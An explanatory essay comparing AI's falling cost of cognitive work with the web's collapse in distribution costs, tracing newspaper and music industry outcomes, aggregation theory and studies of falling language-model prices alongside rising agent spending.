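# AI and the cost of cognitive work, compared with the web and the cost of distribution: what it means for workers and firms

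## The comparison between cheap distribution and cheap cognition

The World Wide Web made it almost free to deliver another copy of anything digital. A newspaper that had needed presses, lorries and delivery boys could put an article before a million more readers for next to nothing, and so could all its competitors. Since about 2022, a number of investors, technology executives and analysts have argued that artificial intelligence is similarly pushing the cost of mental work towards zero, whether the work is writing a report, drawing a picture, programming a website or advising a client. They say firms and workers should expect a similar upheaval.

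AI here mostly means the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text, computer code or plans in reply to written instructions. Companies charge for these models by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer, while training is the expensive process that creates the model. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools and little supervision, which uses far more tokens than answering a single question. Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, cost $50 per million tokens of output in 2026, according to the essay *Commodifying Thinking*, ten times the rate for the weaker Haiku 4.5. At $50, a 1,000-word memo, or roughly 1,300 tokens, costs between six and seven cents to generate, before any charge for the instructions the model reads or the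 reasoning it does along the way.

### The economics, by way of a bakery

A baker must buy an oven before she can sell any bread, and it costs the same whether she sells ten loaves or ten thousand, so it is a fixed cost. Flour is a marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Marginal cost sets the lowest price a seller will accept. The analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026), imagines a factory that cost $1,000 and makes widgets at a marginal cost of $10 each. Its owner will keep selling at any price above $10, even if the sales never pay back the $1,000, because each sale still brings in more than the $10 spent on making the widget.

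Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by putting a scarce resource to one use instead of another. If a baker uses her oven for an hour to make a wedding cake, the opportunity cost is the bread she could have baked in that hour. If the oven would otherwise have been empty, the opportunity cost is zero.

A baker's job is a bundle of tasks: ordering flour, kneading, shaping, baking and serving. A mixing machine replaces her arms in kneading, so it is a substitute for them. It is a complement to her oven and her skill at shaping loaves, which become more valuable when there is more dough. How much more bread she sells at a lower price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. A small price cut raises her takings if the elasticity is two and lowers them if it is one half. The elasticity of substitution measures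 how easily one input can replace another in production. It is close to zero for flour and oven heat, because extra flour can't make up for a cold oven.

In AI, training a model and buying the chips that run it are fixed costs. Analysts disagree about what one more answer costs. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued in January 2025 that "marginal costs now exist again", because the new reasoning models reached better answers by using more tokens on each. Thompson replied that electricity is a small fraction of the cost of a chip, so owners run their chips at full capacity anyway, and the cost that matters is the opportunity cost of chip time. His example is Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for its cloud business because it had given scarce chips to its own products and research first. Its finance chief said the cloud business would have grown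 faster if it had received all the new chips.

The two positions are closer than they look. A company with idle chips can produce one more answer for little more than the cost of the electricity. If its chips are all in use, it has to turn away another customer to produce that answer, and it loses what that customer would have paid. This second situation has no close parallel on the web, where serving one more reader of an article hardly ever meant turning another away.

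### Versions of the claim

The economists' version of the comparison came first and was the narrowest. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) compared AI with the internet of 1995. The internet had lowered the cost of search and communication, and people did more of both. AI, they argued, would lower the cost of prediction, such as forecasting demand or working out a diagnosis from an x-ray. As a precedent, they pointed to photography. Once semiconductors made calculation cheap, engineers replaced the chemistry in photography with arithmetic, which raised the value of digital camera parts and lowered that of film chemicals. They expected cheap prediction to reduce the value of human forecasting in the same way and to increase the value of judgment, which is the weighing of what each possible outcome is worth to the person concerned.

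The weakest part of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument is the claim that judgment complements prediction. One of their examples is the self-driving car, which works by predicting what a human driver would do. Readers pointed out under the post that a machine that predicts the decision itself is a substitute for judgment. The economists' later paper *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) found that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), also by them, assumes that AI tools replace skill in carrying out a task, and leaves open whether a given tool complements judgment.

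Thompson gave the comparison its best-known form in 2022, in Stratechery's *The AI Unbundling*. He describes five steps by which an idea spreads: creation, substantiation (turning the idea into a text or picture), duplication, distribution and consumption. In his account, each major communication technology removed one bottleneck. Writing let people take in an idea without being in the room with its author. The printing press made duplication cheap, which left distribution as the bottleneck, and newspapers made money from distribution until the internet made it free. Thompson argued that the remaining bottleneck was substantiation, and that image and language models were about to remove it. His chain has no step for checking whether the text is correct, which matters much more for a contract or a diagnosis than for an illustration.

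Evan Armstrong made the same point that year in Every's *When Creation Goes To Zero*, writing that the internet pushed distribution costs to zero and that AI will push creation costs to zero. He divided a company's work into creating things, acquiring customers and distributing what it creates, and asked what an economy would look like if firms could compete only on acquiring customers. The rest of the essay is more cautious. Armstrong expected 99 per cent of the disruption to come from people working faster with AI tools, and only 1 per cent from machines that make the whole product. He first applied his claim to all goods with a digital component, which he took to mean everything. The revised version, Every's *When Content Creation Goes to Zero* (2023), limits it to digital goods.

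Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, extended the claim to knowledge. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2024, he predicted that within 15 or 20 years AI would produce new scientific and cultural knowledge "at almost zero marginal cost". Axios' *New AI hype alert* objected that the industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the machinery. Most of that money is fixed cost, which marginal cost excludes. The cost of running the machinery, which Axios also raised, does count against the prediction. So does its example of Wikipedia, which is free to read but still has to ask for donations, because somebody has to pay the fixed costs even when the marginal cost is close to zero.

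In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity, and wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. In March 2026, he foresaw people buying intelligence "from us on a meter", as Gizmodo reported in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. These predictions can both hold if each unit is very cheap and customers use a great many of them, which is how electricity companies make money.

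*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) lists the costs that fell in successive phases of computing: storage and processing from the 1960s, running business processes from the 1990s, communication and coordination from the 2010s, and now "cognitive synthesis", which means working out designs, decisions and plans from goals and knowledge. Schieferdecker does not use the word "zero" for the last phase. A conventional program costs almost nothing to copy and run once it exists, whereas software that calls an AI model uses computing power and energy at every step.

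### The picture for a tenth of a cent

The most quoted numbers come from *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, by Martin Casado and Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z (2023). They argue that the microchip took the marginal cost of computing to zero, the internet did the same for distribution, and generative AI promises to do so for creation. In their example, generating one image took about a second and cost about $0.001 in computing. A designer or photographer would charge hundreds of dollars, but they rounded this down to $100 and assumed an hour of work. On those figures, AI is 100,000 times cheaper and 3,600 times faster. They add that "none of this is scientific" and that models would have to be good at a job before the savings become real.

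The calculation compares a price with an operating cost. The $100 covers the designer's wages, overheads, profit and conversations with the client. The $0.001 covers only the operator's cost of running the computers. It leaves out the training of the model, the operator's margin, and the time of whoever describes the picture and chooses from the results. Thompson's 2022 article illustrates these omissions. He used AI images that he called free, but he disclosed in a footnote that he had paid a $600 annual fee for full rights to them. A customer would have to make 600,000 images a year to bring that fee down to a tenth of a cent each. The images also had errors. The newspaper boy was missing several limbs, and a request for light flooding through a door produced a flood of water.

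Image models have improved a good deal since then, but someone still has to write the prompt and choose an image. If an employee who costs the firm $30 an hour spends ten minutes on this, the picture costs $5.001, still only about a twentieth of the designer's price. But if the computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by less than a tenth of a cent.

Casado and Wang themselves note that earlier AI start-ups had to pay people to catch the machine's errors, which reduced their margins. With generative AI, they write, the user is "effectively the human in the loop". The customer now bears the cost of checking instead of the seller, but Casado and Wang's calculation leaves out that cost for both.

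Most proponents of the comparison have a financial interest in it. Casado and Wang work for a firm that invests in technology companies, and Altman and Suleyman run businesses that sell AI. Every, which published Armstrong's essays, now offers AI tools to its subscribers. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disclose shares in technology companies, and Gans and Goldfarb also disclose interests in start-ups. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check which cost a given figure measures, since a seller will naturally quote the cost of generating an answer, which is the part that falls fastest.

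### Three claims that can fail separately

Taken apart, the comparison contains a claim about prices, a claim about finished work and a claim about consequences.

There is strong evidence that machine cognition is getting cheaper quickly. The relevant measure is the price at fixed capability, which is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a given test. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill.

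That fall may not extend to the cost of cognition, meaning the cost of a finished piece of mental work, including instructing and checking whoever or whatever did it. A model's answer is new each time and may be wrong, so someone has to check it, whereas a copy delivered over the web is identical to the original and needs no checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the economy around this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time, so verification comes to limit how much of the output is worth anything. They suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check them in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, and it would be much weaker if machines could reliably check other machines. They doubt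 this will happen because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

AI prices can fall without making finished work cheaper, even before counting the cost of human review. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices for AI services kept falling while the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell.

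The claim about consequences is that firms and workers will fare as they did under the web. It could fail even if finished work becomes very cheap, and people who make the comparison disagree about what it implies. Armstrong thought existing technology companies would most likely consolidate their power. Thompson suspected in 2022 that AI might centralise the industry less than he had assumed, after seeing image models that anyone could run on a home computer. On work, Casado and Wang expect growth in demand to more than offset the lower cost and so create jobs, whereas Armstrong thought most knowledge work would be automated if progress kept its pace. Thompson expected interchangeable writers and artists to lose ground and distinctive ones to gain it. The investment firm Bridgewater (2023), which drew the same parallel for white-collar work, concluded that a marginal cost near zero can be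 the best or the worst thing to happen to a seller, depending on whether the seller can keep its price up.

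## What the web did to distribution costs and to the firms that lived by them

The web has been changing prices, firms and jobs for about thirty years, so its effects are easier to judge than those of AI. Almost all early internet users were researchers. The internet was privatized between 1990 and 1995, and by 2000 Americans nearly everywhere could get online. Newspapers and record companies had both depended on controlling distribution, the delivery of a finished product to the person who wants it, and both lost that control, with different results.

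### Five costs that fell and one that did not

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) surveys the research on these changes and groups them into five falling costs: searching for information, copying it, transporting it, tracking what people do, and verifying who they are. Early forecasts wrongly predicted the effects of several of these costs falling.

Economists expected easier search to lower prices and make them uniform. Prices did fall, and one study in the survey found that twenty books and twenty CDs were substantially cheaper online than in physical shops. But shops still charged different prices for the same item, partly because sellers learned to influence search results. Retailers of computer memory, for example, drew in customers with a low price on a comparison site and then showed them better products with higher margins.

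Copying a digital file costs almost nothing. Goldfarb and Tucker put more weight on the fact that a file is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Anyone who has a copy can make more, whether or not the producer agrees.

Distance matters less than it did, but cheap transport of information has not brought the "death of distance" that some people predicted. Distance reduces sales through the auction site eBay much less than it reduces ordinary international trade. But people still visit websites from nearby countries more than websites from distant ones, at least on subjects where taste matters.

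Many online services charge their users nothing and use tracking to choose which advertisements to show them. This also surprised economists, who had expected firms to use tracking to charge each customer a different price. Of the five changes, only free delivery damaged newspapers more than tracking did.

The web made verification cheaper, which few people expected because early reports described the internet as a place where everyone would be anonymous. Ratings from earlier buyers allowed strangers to trade on eBay. Reviews on Yelp moved diners from chain restaurants towards independent ones, although some businesses appear to have reviewed themselves. Ratings and reviews show who a seller is and how earlier customers fared, but not whether an article or a contract is correct. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the cost of checking correctness to hold back AI.

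The web did not lower the cost of being noticed as it lowered other distribution costs. Readers have no more hours in the day than they had in 1995, and far more publications compete for those hours. Goldfarb and Tucker describe attention as the scarce good that online media sell to advertisers. Some models predict that advertising should be cheaper online, but Matthew Gentzkow argues that attention costs no less there than offline. Searching also takes effort. Researchers who estimated a shopper's search cost for one more click found it larger than they might have supposed, so people stop looking early. A small shop can now reach anyone with an internet connection, but it may have to pay an advertising platform before anyone sees it.

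### How newspapers lost their advertisers

Before the web, written news reached homes mainly through the local printed newspaper. A newcomer had to pay for presses, lorries and delivery rounds before it had a single reader, so the established paper had something close to a local monopoly on delivery. It used this position to sell readers a bundle of news, sport and job notices at a low price, and it charged local shops, employers and landlords far more to appear in it. In 2005, according to Barthel's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), advertising brought in $49.4 billion and sales of the papers themselves $10.7 billion, so advertisers supplied 82 per cent of the total.

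Thompson argues in Stratechery that advertisers used newspapers because newspapers controlled access to customers, though publishers believed the appeal was appearing beside good journalism. Once delivery was free, a local paper had to compete with every publication in the world, and a story lost its commercial value as soon as it was published. Advertisers no longer needed newspapers to reach customers. At first they could choose among countless websites, and later they moved to platforms such as Google and Facebook, which dealt with users directly and had enough data about them to target each advertisement.

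The best evidence for this account comes from classified advertisements, such as those for jobs, flats and second-hand cars. Around 2000 they supplied an average of 30 per cent of newspapers' revenue, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. Craigslist, a website where most classifieds are free, opened in San Francisco in 1995 and spread slowly to more than 400 places in the United States.

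In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2023) used Craigslist's slow spread across counties between 1995 and 2009 as a natural experiment. They compared newspapers that had relied heavily on classified advertisements with newspapers that had not, to separate the effect of losing classifieds from the internet's other effects on the press. After losing advertisers to Craigslist, the papers that had relied on classifieds cut managers and newsroom staff, including editors who covered politics. They then published less political news and lost readers as a result, particularly those most interested in politics.

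Craigslist charged for few of its listings, so most of the money that newspapers lost to it stayed with the people who had once paid for notices in the paper.

Barthel's figures show how the industry as a whole fared:

| Year | Advertising revenue ($ billion) | Circulation revenue ($ billion) | Weekday circulation (million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 36.1 | 9.7 | 58.2 |
| 2000 | 48.7 | 10.5 | 55.8 |
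| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 | 45.7 |
| 2015 | 20.4 | 10.9 | 37.7 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 20.9 |

Advertising revenue fell by 80 per cent between 2005 and 2022, while readers paid slightly more in total in 2022 than in 2005. In 2020 readers contributed more than advertisers for the first time in a series that goes back to 1956. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the revenue figures after 2012 are estimates from the accounts of a few large publicly traded companies.

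Newspapers tried to sell advertising on their own websites, and the digital share of their advertising revenue rose from 17 per cent in 2011 to 48 per cent in 2022. If those shares hold for the whole industry, the digital share grew because print advertising collapsed. Digital advertising revenue itself barely changed, from about $4.6 billion to $4.7 billion.

Newspaper jobs fell after advertising did. American newspapers employed 365,460 people across all roles in 2005 and 91,550 in the latest count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, according to Fortune (2025). The Courier-Herald dates the later figure to 2024. Newsrooms alone had about 71,000 jobs in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, according to Pew figures cited in InDepthNH's *Among the Latest Cost-Cutting Moves*.

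Some of those jobs reappeared elsewhere in journalism. Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008* reports that newspapers, broadcasters and digital outlets together had about 114,000 newsroom jobs in 2008 and 26 per cent fewer by 2020. Newspapers lost 40,000 jobs, but the total fell by only about 30,000, so other newsrooms must have added roughly one job for every four that newspapers cut.

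The web explains only part of the decline. Weekday circulation peaked at 63.3 million in 1984 and had already fallen by five million by 1995. The steepest fall in advertising also coincided with the recession of 2008 and 2009. The Craigslist study isolates one part of the damage that these other causes cannot explain.

### Why recorded music fared differently

Record companies sold copies of songs, and the web let their customers make copies for themselves. In the late 1990s people began to post songs online without permission, and the music industry's revenue started to fall. Most of the studies that Goldfarb and Tucker reviewed found that free copying reduced revenue, although it might have helped sales by giving people samples or by filling concert halls.

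Music did not get worse, however, after free copying took off in 1999. The economist Joel Waldfogel measured the quality of each period's music from lists of the best albums and from data on its use over time. By both measures, quality had been declining since the early 1990s, and the decline stopped after 1999. He argues that making and distributing an album had also become cheaper, so more musicians could try. Nobody can reliably pick hits in advance, and Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar found that several songs and musicians that had looked marginal went on to sell well. The extra attempts therefore produced some very good records as well as many poor ones.

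Music companies also found a new way to charge, by selling very large bundles. Goldfarb and Tucker explain the principle with films. Suppose one viewer would pay $10 for an action film and $2 for a romance, and another would pay the reverse. At $10 a film, the seller makes one sale to each viewer and takes $20. If it sells both films together for $12, both viewers buy and it takes $24. Copying another song costs almost nothing, so subscription services such as Spotify can offer enormous catalogues for one price. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that between 2013 and 2015 Spotify reduced both music sales and piracy, and that the two effects on revenue roughly cancelled out.

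That is a far better result than newspapers got from moving online, largely because of what each industry owned. A record company holds the copyright in songs that people want to hear again, and can withhold them from a service that will not pay. A newspaper owns the wording of its article, but a rival can report the same facts, and the article is worth little the next day. No law protected the newspaper's hold on local advertisers either, because that hold had rested on the cost of delivery.

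### How free delivery produced very large firms

Free delivery was available to every publisher, so it doesn't by itself explain why Google and Facebook gained so much from it. To explain such gains, Continuations' *World After Capital* imagines a pizzeria that can make one more pizza, and ship it anywhere in the world, for a cent, and argues that it would probably be the only pizza seller in the world. But if a rival had the same invention, the two would compete until the price was close to a cent, and neither would recover its fixed costs unless something besides low costs kept customers with it.

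Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory* that any market has far more customers than suppliers. When every transaction was costly, a distributor could not manage relationships with millions of customers, but it could secure the suppliers. Newspapers employed the journalists, book publishers signed the authors, and television networks bought the programmes. The web made it almost free to deliver digital goods to each customer and to deal with them directly. A firm could now win customers first and use them to attract suppliers.

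Google, for example, offered a better way to find web pages, so people used it. Website owners wanted those visitors, so they arranged their pages to rank well in its results, at no cost to Google. Better results brought more users, and advertisers followed. Thompson calls a firm that gains power over suppliers by winning users this way an aggregator. His Stratechery article *Defining Aggregators* sets three conditions. The firm must have a direct relationship with its users, it must pay nothing extra to serve one more of them, and new users must become cheaper to attract as it grows. The pizzeria fails the last condition because, like most businesses, it would win its keenest customers first and then have to work harder for each new one.

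These conditions exclude some very successful companies. Amazon is not an aggregator when it sells its own inventory, because it has to buy, store and ship every item. Its warehouses and delivery network protect it from competitors because distributing physical goods still costs money. It does act as an aggregator when other merchants sell through its site and bear those costs themselves. A critic quoted in Stratechery objected that the theory assumes zero distribution costs but is presented as a description of the real economy. The objection is fair for physical goods but much weaker for search or social media. The theory's boundaries are also unclear, since Thompson counts Uber as an aggregator even though it must check each driver and vehicle, which slows its growth.

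The low distribution costs that made aggregators possible also let small suppliers into the market. A person can publish videos on YouTube or sell goods through Amazon without owning a studio or a shop. As more suppliers enter, customers find it harder to choose among them, and a service that sorts them becomes more useful. So the number of small suppliers and the size of the largest firms grew together. The small suppliers got cheap access to a huge market but came to depend on a few companies to be noticed in it.

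### The long tail

In 2006 the writer Chris Anderson predicted that sales would shift towards the "long tail", the many products that each sell only a few copies. A shop has to fill its limited shelves with popular items, whereas a website can list almost everything and help people find it. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester found partial support for this in the sales of a single retailer, whose customers bought a wider variety of products online than offline.

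Easier search can help bestsellers too, as Goldfarb and Tucker explain. If everyone can find the best product and the seller can copy it without limit, many people who used to settle for a local second-best will switch to it. A theoretical model by Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat shows how bestsellers and niche products can both gain at once, at the expense of those in the middle. The balance depends partly on how a website makes recommendations. If it shows what buyers of an item also bought, it will recommend Harry Potter to nearly everyone, because so many people buy it. Recommending products that those buyers choose more often than other shoppers do will turn up more obscure titles.

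Newspapers fit this pattern of a squeezed middle. On Barthel's main measure, weekday circulation fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2022. Including digital subscribers to the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* turns that into a 24 per cent rise, although subscriptions and circulation are not quite the same. Among the smallest outlets, Medill researchers identified 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Many of the papers in between have gone. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that about 5,400 papers remain of the nearly 9,000 in 2004, and that 238 counties have no local news source.

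Anderson was right that variety would grow, but the expectation that bestsellers would lose ground as a result has held up much less well. Consumers may also gain less from online variety than it first appeared, because people in the same area tend to share tastes and local shops already stock much of what they want. Quan and Williams found that allowing for this reduced the estimated gain by 30 per cent.

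### How long it took, and what to expect if AI follows

Newspaper advertising revenue rose by 37 per cent in the first ten years of the commercial web, so the figures showed no sign of harm in 2005. Revenue then fell by 44 per cent in four years, and by 2013 it was less than half its peak. Slow adoption by readers explains only part of the delay, because most Americans were online well before the fall began. The services that took advertisers away also had to be built and to spread. Craigslist, for example, was still reaching new counties in 2009.

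Newspapers are still declining. According to the Local News Initiative, 170 American newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* gives federal figures, counted differently from Medill's, that show newspaper employment falling from 85,700 to 78,800 in 2025. Music companies had much less warning than newspapers, because their revenue began to fall within a few years of the web's commercial start.

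If cheap cognition works like cheap distribution, it should have these effects:

- The firms that lose most will be those whose profits depended on mental work being expensive, even if customers want more of that work than ever.
- Customers will keep part of the money that established firms lose, as people with a flat to let did when they moved to Craigslist.
- Small producers will multiply and a few firms with direct access to customers will grow very large, while many mid-sized firms shrink or close. Thompson still bets in Stratechery that control of customers will matter most in AI, despite the shortage of chips.
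- Producers will spend more of their effort on getting noticed.
- Established firms will cut jobs faster than new firms in the same trade create them.
- Revenue and employment in the affected industries may hold up for years before they fall.

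## How far the price of running language models has fallen, and why spending has risen

List prices alone give a misleading picture of how much cheaper language models have become, because a price trend is only informative if it compares models of equal ability. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, its first commercial language model, and Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, points out that the company charged the same $60 for its first advanced reasoning model years later. But the newer model could do much more, and by then a model as good as GPT-3 cost six cents per million tokens, a thousandth of the original price.

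### Holding ability constant

Researchers use tests to measure the price of a fixed level of capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least spending a model needs to reach a chosen score. A model that can't reach the score at any expense has no such figure. The price at fixed capability is the lowest figure among all the models on sale, and repeating the measurement for later dates gives the trend.

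Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost and abilities of AI, applied a version of this method to six tests in 2025. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions at PhD level. GPT-4 got 33 per cent of them right in March 2023, and these later models did at least as well for less:

| Model | Release | Score (%) | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | $37.50 |
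| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months, and a line fitted through the six points falls 40-fold a year. These are prices per token, so a buyer saves nothing if a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens to answer the same question. The number of tokens per answer mattered little in 2023, but it matters a great deal for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

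### Five to ten times cheaper a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole test instead. They took the number of tokens each model used on the test and multiplied it by the lowest price on the market, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

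Here "price" is the cost of running the test once, and time is in years. The logit of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It stretches the top of the scale, so going from 90 to 93 per cent counts about as much as going from 50 to 60. The score term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures how the price changes each year for the same score. If c is −1.67, the price is multiplied by about 0.19 each year, a 5.3-fold fall.

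Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 data points and is too uncertain to rule out a rise in cost. They summarise the results as a fall of five to ten times a year. When all models were included, the fall was slower on every test.

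To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of the chips. The price of these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30 per cent cheaper each year. Allowing for that leaves a threefold annual fall, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and training small models to imitate larger ones. This remainder also includes the effect of anything else the calculation leaves out. Prices of all models together, including those that only their developers can sell, fell a little faster, probably because competition was reducing profit margins.

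When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond, they also found that prices fell much faster for the strongest group (31-fold a year) than for the weakest (1.7-fold). So a firm that uses AI for simple work, such as sorting emails, has much less to gain from waiting for prices to fall than a firm whose work needs the best models.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged much more widely, from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall a year. The highest estimate corresponds to the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in seven months. A line fitted to four models and extended to a full year gives a fall of about 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per test and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also counted the extra tokens that reasoning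 models use.

Epoch AI has since moved towards their view. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the annual fall at very roughly five- to tenfold. It warns that the older estimates ignored reasoning models and were unusually vulnerable to contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. Roodman later estimated a 13-fold annual fall, which Epoch AI presented in September 2026 as faster than for any other transformative technology. That estimate also counts the cost of completing whole tasks.

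### Why the average buyer sees a smaller fall

All these figures track the lowest price of reaching a given score. Most buyers use other models, whose prices rarely change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every company. After adjusting for ability, speed and other features, it found that prices fell by 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year, because many used the savings to buy better models.

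Almost all of the 71 per cent fall came from new models. For models already on sale, average prices weighted by use rose by about 11 per cent a year, mainly because two popular ones came off their introductory offers. A customer who stays with the same model therefore sees almost none of that fall. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models by changing one line of text, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts.

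Zhu estimates a slower decline in list prices of about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range from 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when several cheap, capable models appeared. Prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. These figures are averages across all the models for which Zhu had test scores, so they move less than the price of the best-value model. They also depend on which tests are in the index. Leaving out six tests that showed signs of contamination made the estimated fall much smaller under two of the three statistical methods Zhu tried.

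Zhu's evidence on the price of a completed task is weaker. The data do not establish whether that price has fallen. They rely on token counts from summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models in Roodman's data on the cheapest ways to complete a task. For now, the studies of whole tests by Gundlach and Roodman are better evidence of what a fixed piece of machine work costs.

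Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, took a simpler approach and tracked token prices in three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, while flagship models showed no clear trend. Du defines the tiers by price, though, so a flagship model whose price falls far enough leaves the flagship tier, and its price cut isn't counted there. This makes the lack of a trend among flagships less surprising. Du's figures still show how much prices for reasoning models depended on competition. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market in early 2025 with a reasoning model at $0.55.

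The different rates are easier to compare when each is expressed as the number of times cheaper something becomes in a year:

| Source | What became cheaper | Times cheaper per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI (2025) | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | Completing a task at a given level of ability | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 |
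| Zhang and colleagues | A token on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | 3.4 |
| Du | A token from an economy model | 1.9 |
| Zhu | A token at list price, adjusted for quality | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The average token customers bought | 1.2 |

A cheap model can quickly approach the performance of an expensive one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which in July 2026 had a list price of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5, a flagship released eleven weeks earlier at $5 and $30. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 tests they shared, including 7 of the 10 that involved professional work or working as an agent. It was far worse at finding information in very long documents, scoring 41 per cent against 82. The most capable models remain expensive. Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, not much less than GPT-3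 did in 2020.

### How a bill can rise while prices fall

Suppose a firm has a task that takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs ten cents. The price then falls to $1 per million, but the firm moves the task to an agent that uses 200,000 tokens, and the cost doubles to twenty cents. If the firm also finds the agent useful enough to give it three times as many tasks, its total spending is six times what it was.

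Part of the increase in spending comes from customers who keep moving to new models near the top of the market, where prices stay high. On OpenRouter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 per cent of paid revenue in early 2025. Within four weeks of its successor's release, it had lost three quarters of that share, even though its price and abilities had not changed. The typical leading model lost half its revenue share within about twelve weeks.

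Longer reasoning adds to the cost of each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on tests rose by 3 to 18 times a year, even as any given score became cheaper to reach. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per test. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost around $3,000 per task in its most intensive setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

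Agents use even more tokens, partly because a model keeps no memory between steps, so the software running it has to resend the earlier material each time. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of new material. The new material totals 40,000 tokens, but the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, or 420,000 in all. Doubling the number of steps to 40 roughly quadruples the total, to 1.64 million. Caching, in which sellers store recently processed text and charge much less to reuse it, reduces the cost but does not eliminate it.

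Watkins cites a study of eight leading models in which an agent used about a thousand times as many tokens on a programming task as a chat request would. Most of the cost came from text the agent had to reread. The same task could take up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another, and the models systematically underestimated how many they would need. A firm that uses an agent for a job can therefore only roughly predict the price.

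A thousandfold increase in tokens can reflect a larger job rather than a higher cost for the same work. A chat request might ask how to fix a line of code, whereas an agent may find the fault, change several files and test the program. The sensible comparison is between the agent's full cost, including the time people spend instructing and checking it, and what a person would charge for the whole job.

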